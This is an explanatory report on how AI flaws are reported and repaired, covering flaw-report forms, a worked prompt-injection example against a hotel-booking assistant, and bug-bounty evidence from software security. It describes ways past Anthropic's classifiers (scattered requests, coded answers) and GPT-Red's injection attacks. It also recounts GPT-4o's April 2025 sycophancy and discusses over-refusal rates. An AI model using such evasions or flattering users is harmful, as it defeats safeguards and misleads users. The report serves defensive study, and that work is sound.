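A flaw in one assistant often affects others, as Brave found with AI browsers. If the student in Braga discovered that her restaurant page also fools three rival assistants, she would have to find and fill in three more forms. If the hotel company built its assistant on somebody else's model, she may not know whom to tell. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either pass relevant reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which models they use and where to report flaws.

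Longpre and colleagues compared how much work it takes to report a flaw through 12 systems, including bounties and report forms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, incident databases, and bodies that coordinate the handling of software vulnerabilities. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Nine provided for public disclosure and eight for some coordination with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with their competitors.

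FLARE-AI is an open-source alternative for reporting AI flaws, built after consultation with 49 people from 32 organisations. Its form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the form stops the report and directs the user to the proper authorities. The other answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and users can fill in up to 30.

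The software then produces a report that both people and programs can read. The student can download it and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. If she names the affected model, the software suggests recipients. It does not store a copy unless she sends one, so she can prepare a report without identifying herself. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports this way.

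Sharing reports so widely increases the risk that an unfixed flaw will leak, and Longpre and colleagues accept that people could abuse the system if it lacks proper access controls. Someone could also send a worthless machine-written report to twenty companies as easily as to one. A coordinator could reduce both problems by reproducing the flaw once and then alerting the affected developers, though someone would have to pay for that work.

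There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed sooner. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads more people to report flaws, speeds up triage and helps developers coordinate better.

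## Turning findings into changes in the model

After staff confirm a reported flaw, engineers still have to change the model or the software around it. They also have to check that the change stops similar attacks that nobody has tried yet, which is much harder than making a model ignore one web page.

### One finding, step by step

The red team found that the invented hotel-booking assistant forwarded a guest's booking codes after reading a hotel's web page. The numbers in this example are made up.

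The engineers first rerun the attack on the same release candidate, with the same standing instructions and a saved copy of the page. The red team succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts, which fits a true rate from about 12% to 54%. That range is too wide to measure progress against, so the engineers make 200 attempts. They succeed in 58, which narrows the range to between 23% and 36%.

Next they look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. They swap the hotel's name, move the planted text around the page and try last month's version of the assistant. Suppose the attack works with any name and on both versions, but only when the planted text resembles a notice from the booking service. Then blocking this one hotel wouldn't stop the attack, and the latest round of training didn't cause the weakness.

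Sometimes the cause is in the software around a model rather than in the model itself. During an early test of Anthropic's safeguard classifiers, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through afterwards, so retraining the classifier would not have fixed the problem.

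The engineers then choose where to fix the flaw and can use more than one fix. The attack failed in all 20 attempts when the assistant had to show a confirmation box before sending mail, so the developer turns on the box for everyone and starts work on a lasting repair.

The team needs variants of the attack for that repair. A language model writes 1,500 of them in 30 families of 50, each family using a different method, such as another language or a calendar invitation instead of a web page. The team sets ten whole families aside for testing and trains on the other twenty. It also writes harmless look-alikes, such as a page that asks guests to email their booking code to reception if they want a late check-out. Without these, the assistant might learn to ignore every request on a hotel's page, including the ones its user wants it to follow.

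If the team split the 1,500 pages at random instead, nearly every test page would closely resemble a page in the training data, and the score would be too good. Anthropic's researchers have used two stricter splits. Sharma and colleagues tested on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques absent from the training data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data.

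After training, the attack succeeds on 2 of the 1,000 pages from the training families and on 20 of the 500 pages that the team held back. Seventeen of those 20 are calendar invitations. The engineers can move that family into the training data, but then they need a new family to test on.

The assistant might have become safer by becoming less useful, so the team gives the old and new versions the same 5,000 ordinary tasks. The old version wrongly refuses 25 of them and the new one 55, a rise from 0.5% to 1.1%. At 100,000 bookings a day, that is 600 more wrongful refusals every day. Someone has to decide whether the repair is worth the extra refusals or needs more harmless examples.

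At release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users first and keeps the old one ready. It can also run a classifier in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without blocking any of it. Cunningham and colleagues did this with their final system for a month and measured what share of real requests it would have refused.

Finally, the engineers add the page and its variants to the regression suite, the set of past failures that they rerun on every new version. They have to run each page many times, as a triager does with a reported attack, because a page that causes a failure in 5% of runs has about a 36% chance of causing none in twenty runs.

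A suite of stored pages also gets easier to pass as developers train on similar ones. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a more demanding arrangement at Google DeepMind in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. The company continuously runs a set of attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, and the attacks adapt to the defence under test. Shi and colleagues found that many defences did well on a fixed test set but failed after small changes to the attack.

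### Comparing the fixes

In supervised training, the model learns to copy good responses to attack pages. In reinforcement learning against an attacker, a second model generates attacks and earns a reward when one works, while the first model earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its user's task. The times below are rough estimates, based where possible on the cases later in this section.

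| Fix | Time to reach users | Main cost | How well it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule or new standing instructions | Hours to days | Extra clicks, lost features | A confirmation box works against any wording if users read it; the model may ignore a written instruction |
| Retrained safeguard classifier | Days to weeks | Computing on every request; blocked harmless requests | Until attackers find a disguise that the classifier misses |
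| Supervised examples | Weeks | Writing the examples; retesting the whole model | Well against similar attacks, less well against new kinds |
| Reinforcement learning against an attacker | Months for the first round | A great deal of computing | Against many variants, but only of the kinds the attacker can try in training |

The worse a flaw is, the faster a developer should respond. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Staff score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the overall level is 0 regardless of the other factors. Staff may raise the calculated level but not lower it, which is sensible because the company is grading its own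 flaws.

The scale grades a jailbreak against the tools available at the time. A jailbreak that made a model find the Log4Shell vulnerability in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. Developers should therefore regrade old findings now and then, since some will have become less urgent.

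### What a low failure rate means

By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance of success each will succeed at least once 63% of the time. Cutting the chance per attempt to 0.1% lowers this to 9.5%. That helps a lot against someone who stops at 100 attempts, but an attacker who makes 1,000 still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

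After a repair, engineers often see no successful attacks, but the true success rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper bound on the success rate at 95% confidence, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Attempts, all of which failed | Highest true rate the test allows | Chance that 100 further attempts at that rate include a success |
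|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The 20 unsuccessful attacks with the confirmation box are thus compatible with a success rate of almost 14%. To be 95% confident that an attacker has less than a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, a developer needs about 2,850 test attempts with no successes, which requires automating the test.

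These formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some real attacks work more often than others. An average success rate of 0.1% across 1,000 planted pages could mean that each page works once in a thousand tries, or that one page always works and the rest never do. In the second case, a thief who finds the working page can rob every guest who visits it. A developer should report the success rate of the best attack alongside the average.

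Some harmful projects need many correct answers, and the more they need, the less likely an attacker is to get them all. Sharma and colleagues model a weapons process as a series of steps, with a 60% chance that the attacker gets a detailed answer to each, which was the score of their most successful tester. If there were ten independent steps, the attacker would get all ten detailed answers 0.6% of the time. The researchers call the model illustrative, and a real attacker could retry the steps that failed.

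### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented repairs are to Anthropic's safeguard classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model uses these rules to write thousands of requests and answers, which software then translates, paraphrases and disguises to produce more training data. One classifier checks the user's input, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it mid-sentence.

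For the first bounty, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and about 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on this (range 3,242 to 7,417). They sent in 113 reports and earned $95,000 in total, including small payments for filling in surveys. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that scored points but were of little use.

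The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was far too strict to release. The team wrote a longer list of permitted content, retrained smaller classifiers with rules about chemical weapons, and ran an automated test. According to Anthropic, the share of successful jailbreaks fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points over the model without classifiers, or 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The rise in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

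In that automated test, no single disguise worked for all ten questions. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people held more than 300,000 chats and that four teams got through all eight levels, sharing $55,000. One of those teams used a universal jailbreak and another came close. The automated test had not revealed this weakness, probably because it only combined tricks that the researchers already knew or could think of.

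Later that year Anthropic moved its bounty to the classifiers protecting a newer model, Claude Opus 4. Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request across a long, innocent-looking text so the input classifier missed it. They could also have the model answer in a code that looked harmless to a classifier reading only the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier instead of training the output classifier to recognise each code. The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request, which usually contains the key to the code. It also works against codes that nobody has invented yet, but it increased the computation needed for the safeguards by half.

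To reduce computation, they put a lightweight classifier in front that passes only suspicious exchanges to the one that needs more compute. Its false alarms matter less because they lead to a second check, not a refusal. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the protected model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe averages its scores over many tokens, which stops one alarming word from cutting off a harmless answer. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with a classifier's.

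The table counts "high-risk" findings, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
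| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost certainly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers made so few finds. If the final system were no better than the earlier design, testers would still do this badly against it about 15% of the time. The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is somewhat stronger. Testers made 8 high-risk finds in 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems, and an improvement this large over the earlier design would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Even this comparison assumes that attempts are independent, although one persistent tester can make thousands. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments partway through.

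Anthropic reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 test to 0.05%. Compared with the version of the earlier design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, which refused 0.073% of requests, the fall is about a third.

No tester in the bounty found a jailbreak that got either of the two-stage systems to answer all eight questions. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the first of these systems, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty measures what its participants can do for the money on offer, and a government's specialists may do better than they can.

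Disguising a request to get past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. In one test, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% with one disguise that attackers had used and 32.3% with another. The large difference between the two disguises worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that somebody could design one that reduces accuracy even less.

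### Training against an attacker

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes an early version of the whole process, a five-stage "break-fix" cycle that Microsoft repeated for its small Phi-3 models. One team collected safety examples, trained the model on them and ran standard tests. A separate red team then attacked the best candidate models, and the first team used the red team's findings to choose which examples to write next.

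After several rounds, the amount of harmful content the models produced in response to a set of the red team's prompts had fallen by an average of 75%. That figure probably overstates the improvement, since the red team's findings had also shaped the training data. A later model in the series, Phi-3.5-MoE, was still vulnerable to role-play over several messages in all four languages the team tried.

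A drawback of the cycle was over-refusal. On XSTest, which contains 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones, Phi-3-medium refused 79% of the unsafe requests and 12.4% of the safe ones. Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% and 2.4%, respectively, which shows that a model can be about as strict with harmful requests while making only a fifth as many false refusals.

People wrote many of the attacks on Phi-3 with the help of software. OpenAI has since handed much of this kind of work to models, as in the loop described earlier that trains the ChatGPT Atlas agent against an automated attacker. The attacker could test each idea on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In December 2025, OpenAI released a retrained agent to all users after finding a new class of prompt injections. Engineers also used the logs of successful attacks to improve monitoring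 and the agent's standing instructions. OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the update.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a stronger attacker, which trained against a group of defending models while they trained against it. In each exercise, GPT-Red controlled something specific, such as part of a web page or the body of an email, and had to make the defender misbehave. As the defenders improved, it had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards. OpenAI used as much computing power for this as for some of its largest post-training runs. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and keeps GPT-Red inside the company.

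OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers in scenarios that were new to GPT-Red, with the older GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or hours on either side, and software can make far more attempts than a person. The gap may therefore not reflect a difference in skill, though that hardly matters to a developer that only wants to find flaws.

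GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning. These attacks worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but they work on the repaired model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of what OpenAI calls GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

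OpenAI measured all this itself, on its own model and with its own attacker. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the 0.05% measures its resistance to a familiar attacker in new settings. A new attacker trained from the start against GPT-5.6 would be a fairer test. The rate is also an average over all attempts, so it could be low even if one attack works every time. On several tests of planted instructions in web pages and developer tools, the kind of attack that threatens the hotel assistant, OpenAI reports only that the model scores above 97%, so the failure rate could be up to 3%. Attackers may still be able to use even the much-reduced class of attacks. If the success rate were 9%, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once.

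OpenAI says it checked for over-refusal and found normal abilities unaffected, but it published no numbers. Shi and colleagues similarly found that training Gemini on attacks doesn't have to make it noticeably worse at other tasks, if the developer makes an effort to avoid this. They also consider such training insufficient by itself, because nobody can list every possible attack. Some models that were better at following instructions were easier to hijack, so a developer can't count on a more capable version to solve the problem.

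### When the repair blocks too much

A safeguard classifier screens every user's requests, but very few users are attackers. If 10 requests in a million are attacks, and the classifier catches 95% of them while blocking 0.05% of harmless requests, it will block about 500 harmless requests and 9 or 10 attacks. Fewer than 2 in 100 blocked requests are then attacks. A developer can accept this for requests about weapons, where one missed attack could be a disaster, but it is hard to justify for rude jokes.

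Anthropic had to both tighten and loosen its classifiers in the summer of 2026. Before the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, testers attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and according to Anthropic none found a universal jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way past the safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone on 12 June.

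Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding because weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The repair took less than three weeks. The new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one, though Anthropic did not say by how much.

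Some of this over-blocking was deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier reaches only those requests. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. It used its largest margin yet for Fable 5, which at launch refused almost every question about biology. A weaker model answered those questions instead, which irritates users less than a refusal.

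Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company reversed part of this in August. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses, such as explaining a patient's lab results, and asked a range of experts to comment. They then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests but gives no figure for those it misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety. Virology and toxicology remain blocked.

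### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The loop can also fail when people notice a problem in time. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

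OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked good when tested alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version, and OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

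The A/B test was a particularly poor check in this case because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well on the test.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it had kept the old model and the fault lay in a single update.

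OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, to treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a release even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to testers who try the model by hand. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

The promise to stop a release over a tester's impression is the most important of these and the hardest to keep. Testers can find something slightly odd in almost any new model, and a company that stopped every time would release almost nothing. A practical rule would be to turn the impression into a quick test before deciding whether to stop. In April 2025, staff could have spent an afternoon giving the old and new versions fifty bad business plans and counting how often each one praised them.

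### Why repairs fail

A developer can overestimate how well a repair works even if it never trains on the test questions. Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a repair on the same 500 held-back pages, and all 20 have a true failure rate of 4%. By luck alone, the best one will score about 2.4%, and they will pick it. To estimate its failure rate fairly, they need a second set of pages that they use only once, after they have chosen. Careful researchers make this mistake too. In one experiment, Cunningham and colleagues chose how much weight to give the probe and the classifier by minimising successful attacks on the test set itself. This probably made little difference, since equal weights did almost as well.

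Another common mistake is to train the model to resist one wording of an attack without fixing the underlying weakness. If engineers train the hotel assistant on 1,000 copies of the original page with different hotel names, it may learn to ignore that paragraph but still obey one that is worded differently. Testing on the held-back families would expose this, as would giving a red-teamer who knows what the engineers changed a day to break the repaired version. Pressure to close a report discourages such testing, because the original page stops working long before the flaw is gone.

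Some findings never reach the people who train the model. OpenAI's researchers were working on problems close to sycophancy, but their work had not become part of the release process. A bounty report can get lost in the same way. The security team adds a filter, pays the student who found the flaw and closes the ticket, but never tells the training team. Six months later the developer moves the assistant to a new model, somebody removes the old filter because nobody remembers what it was for, and the attack from the restaurant's page works again. To prevent this, the developer can keep a report open until its attack is in the regression suite and a named person on the training team has either used it or written down why not.

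## Evidence from software security

Even a lasting repair prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and exploited the flaw before the developer later fixed it or retired the software. Software researchers have argued for more than twenty years about how often this is the case.

### The case against looking for flaws

Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (presented in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005) that reporting flaws may do more harm than good. He worried that attackers also learn about a flaw when the vendor releases a patch, and that many users install the patch months late.

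Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she reports it, attackers will go after unpatched machines, at a cost of *C*pub. If she keeps quiet and no attacker finds it, the cost is zero. If an attacker does find it, there is first a period of secret attacks, which costs *C*priv, and then the flaw becomes public and costs *C*pub as well. With *p* as the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected cost only if

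*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

*p* must be above 50% if secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, but only above 10% if they do nine times as much. The calculation assumes that the researcher found the flaw before any attacker did. If attackers are already using the flaw, reporting it helps immediately.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla checked whether researchers were using up the supply of flaws, which should make them find the remaining ones more and more slowly. He grouped 1,391 flaws from a public database by the year they entered the software, and only the 1999 group showed a clear slowdown. When he pooled all the years, which exaggerates any slowdown, it still took about two and a half years to find half the flaws. If the supply is practically endless, an attacker is very unlikely to find the same flaw as a researcher, and the researcher's report does only harm.

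Rescorla conceded that people sometimes find the same flaw independently, probably because a few flaws are obvious. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Rescorla (2004) said that how often this happens was an open question that needed more study.

### How often two people find the same flaw

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) looked for software flaws that more than one person had found independently. Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 credited people with reporting 182 flaws. Ozment checked public reports, wrote to the people involved, and confirmed that 14 of the flaws (7.7%) had each been found independently by two or three people. Microsoft first heard of one of these flaws on 6 May 2004 and received two more reports of it by 7 July, six days before it released the patch.

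The true rate is probably higher, because Ozment could count only people who reported a flaw while Microsoft was still working on the patch, and an attacker would not have reported it. He also gives good reasons to expect different people to find the same flaws. They use the same tools and search the same security-critical parts of a program, and when somebody publishes a new type of flaw, others start looking for more examples.

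Ozment also questioned whether the supply of flaws is endless. He traced flaws in the operating system OpenBSD 2.2 back to the code that introduced them. Two statistical models fitted the data, one estimating that about 4 flaws remained undiscovered after 30 months and the other about 11. He acknowledged that models without any depletion might fit too. In a note added later, Ozment says that a larger study he wrote with Stuart Schechter, *Milk or Wine* (2006), also found a decline in the rate at which people reported flaws in OpenBSD's old code, though it was later and slower. Fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking, which Ozment's original analysis could not rule out.

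These replies weaken Rescorla's assumption that rediscovery is negligible, but they don't show that his condition holds. At *p* = 7.7%, secret attacks would have to do 12 times as much damage as public ones before reporting was worthwhile. The result therefore depends heavily on the damage from public attacks, *C*pub, which is small if nearly everyone gets the patch within days.

### Rediscovery in Chromium and Firefox

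*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of these studies. It covers 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, from 2008 to 2022, and 6,066 on Firefox from 2012 to 2022.

Both projects mark a report as a duplicate if someone has already reported the flaw. Atefi and colleagues traced each duplicate to the original report and counted it as a rediscovery if the two came from different people. They removed cases where Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had opened a second report only to complete the first.

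They then compared stable releases, which ordinary people use, with development releases, which mostly testers use. For Chromium, they left out flaws that affected both types.

| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 8,152 | 5,325 | 3,002 | 3,064 |
| Flaws that somebody rediscovered | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
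| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days to fix | 80.7 | 12.4 | 73.6 | 103.4 |

Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws are harder to find in Chromium's stable releases than in its development releases, because testers have already removed many of the easy ones during development. The rediscovery rate was only twice as high in stable releases, even though those releases had more than six times as many outside reporters and each flaw stayed open more than six times as long. Making the remaining flaws harder to find would be a real benefit of looking for flaws.

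The Firefox evidence is weaker. Firefox's stable releases had 45% more outside reporters and a lower rediscovery rate, but their flaws also stayed open for less time. In both projects, the number of reporters is an imperfect measure of effort because it leaves out people who searched and found nothing.

Rediscoveries also cluster soon after the first report. Among Chromium flaws that were still open, the fitted chance of a rediscovery falls from about 1% on the first day to about 0.1% on the thirtieth. There seems to be a limited pool of easy-to-find flaws that several people discover at around the same time, and a larger number that can stay hidden for years. A vendor therefore has good reason to work quickly on a fix in the first week after a report.

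The curve also gives an estimate of *p* for a flaw that nobody fixes. Extended to two years, it implies that somebody would rediscover about a fifth of Chromium flaws. At that rate, reporting is worthwhile if secret attacks do more than about four times as much damage as public ones. The estimate is crude because the published curve covers only 100 days and its coefficients are heavily rounded. The curve also measures how often people who report flaws find the same ones, and attackers may be better or worse at finding them.

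### What outsiders find and what attackers use

A bounty adds little if outsiders find only what employees would find anyway. Atefi and colleagues compared 12,221 outside reports on Chromium with 13,137 internal ones, and 1,837 outside reports on Firefox with 4,229 internal ones. In both projects, outside and internal reports differed significantly in the type and severity of the flaw, and in the part of the browser, programming language and release affected.

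In Chromium, employees most often reported code that reads or writes outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported code that uses memory the program has already freed. About 79% of outside reports concerned stable releases, compared with 50% of internal ones. Outsiders also reported more critical flaws than employees did.

This is fairly good evidence that outsiders help find flaws. It doesn't show that employees would have missed these flaws, since the employees may have been working on other parts of the browser.

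The researchers also looked for flaws that attackers had used. They started from a US government catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, then searched the comments on each report for phrases such as "exploited in the wild". They found 37 such flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox.

| | Exploited flaws | Flaws reported by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium: affects a stable release | 100% | 78.9% |
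| Chromium: high severity | 71.4% | 45.3% |
| Firefox: affects a stable release | 88.9% | 57.5% |
| Firefox: critical severity | 62.5% | 25.8% |

All four differences are statistically significant. XPConnect, the most commonly exploited component of Firefox, was also fairly rare in outside reports. But out-of-bounds memory errors, the type of flaw attackers used most, were common in outside reports on both browsers. Atefi and colleagues suggest that vendors reward bug hunters for concentrating on the kinds of flaws attackers use, but warn that the results may not generalise from so few cases.

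So few cases can support only broad statements. If all 37 exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, the true share is probably above 90%. The severity figures are much less precise. The 62.5% for Firefox probably means 10 of the 16 flaws with a recorded severity, so the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. Eighteen flaws are too few to compare dozens of browser components reliably.

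The count depends on the method. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Chromium alone, found 170 exploited flaws by searching the comments for similar phrases and checking the results by hand. The later study covered a longer period but found 37.

Even a perfect list of exploited flaws would not show how many attacks the bounties had prevented. As expected, exploited flaws are mostly in stable releases, because attackers have little reason to target a development release that hardly anyone uses. A flaw that a hunter finds during development never reaches ordinary users, so it never appears on the list. If bounties worked perfectly, there would be no overlap between the flaws that hunters found and the flaws that attackers exploited.

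### What bounties cost and what they bring in

Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* (2020), used public data from the platform HackerOne. The average program paid about $84,000 a year for 156 valid reports, 13 of them critical, or roughly $540 per valid report. That figure excludes platform fees and the time staff spend rejecting invalid reports.

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) uses HackerOne's own records, including those of private bounties, and covers more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. Ng worked for HackerOne, which sells bug bounty services. The median bounty received four valid reports a month, or 48 a year. Walshe and Simpson's average is higher partly because a few very busy bounties raise it.

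Sridhar and Ng estimate that doubling the reward would increase the number of valid reports by only 10% to 20%, close to the later estimate for all bugs in Google's bounty. They could not account for severity, so they may have underestimated the effect of money on reports of the most severe bugs. A company's revenue and fame made almost no difference to how many reports it received, which is encouraging for small companies.

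Older bounties received fewer reports. A bounty at the 75th percentile for age got about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th. Hunters may have already found most of the flaws, or they may have moved on to newer bounties where easy money was still available. But Walshe and Simpson plotted reports over the lifetimes of six bounties and saw a fairly constant rate after the initial rush. Neither study measured how many hours people spent searching, so the number of reports can't show whether the software became safer.

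A bounty may also change how the vendor behaves. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) presents a game-theoretic model of a vendor, friendly hackers and malicious ones. In the model, a vendor with a bounty makes more profit and releases its software earlier, with more flaws in it, because it expects friendly hackers to find some of them after release.

Suppose a vendor without a bounty would test a program for another two months and release it with 40 flaws. With a bounty, it releases the program now with 60, and hunters find 30 in the first year. The bounty appears successful because only 30 flaws remain at the end of the year, but users started with 20 more flaws than they would have had without it, when attackers could also look for them. The model does not show how often real vendors release early for this reason. An AI developer could be tempted to do the same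 if it can update a safeguard classifier after release.

### Bounties and breaches

None of these studies shows that bounties reduce breaches. *Hacking for good* measures valid reports, and the browser studies count exploited flaws without comparing vendors that had bounties with similar vendors that didn't.

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, another game-theoretic study, gives some raw breach counts. Between 2019 and the COVID-19 outbreak, major breaches at firms with bounties went from nine to eight, while those at other firms went from 71 to 97. If bounties had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 40% of the time. Firms with bounties also tend to differ from others in many ways, such as the size of their security teams. The study's main result comes from a theoretical model, in which a bounty improves security overall but can make the remaining attackers try harder.

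A better study could compare similar companies that started bounties at different times. Even then, companies may start a bounty because they have just had a breach or fear one. Sridhar and Ng make a similar assumption when they use news of major breaches to predict how many companies will join HackerOne.

Ozment summarises a 2004 study by Arora and colleagues, who found that vendors patch sooner, and are more likely to patch at all, when researchers publish a flaw immediately instead of giving the vendor time. Attacks on the flaw also increase, so users may end up worse off. The study doesn't test whether companies with a disclosure policy suffer fewer breaches.

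### How far this applies to AI models

As with software vulnerabilities, finding a jailbreak in an AI model prevents harm only if somebody would otherwise have used it, or something close to it, for a harmful purpose. Outsiders probably also find different flaws from employees, and, as with red teams, several people probably find the same easy ones.

Rescorla's objection is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. When the developer updates a classifier, every user gets the new version at once, so attackers have no unpatched copies to exploit. This makes *C*pub small, so reporting can be worthwhile even if *p* is low. For an open-weight model, the objection is stronger than it was for software in 2004, because people can keep using the old copy and some of them want the flaw.

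The comparison fails because fixes work differently in software and in models. When a programmer corrects a memory error, the old attack no longer works on any later version unless someone reintroduces the error, though the correction may create a new bug. A model trained to resist one form of an attack may still fail against another, as the hotel-booking assistant did with calendar invitations.

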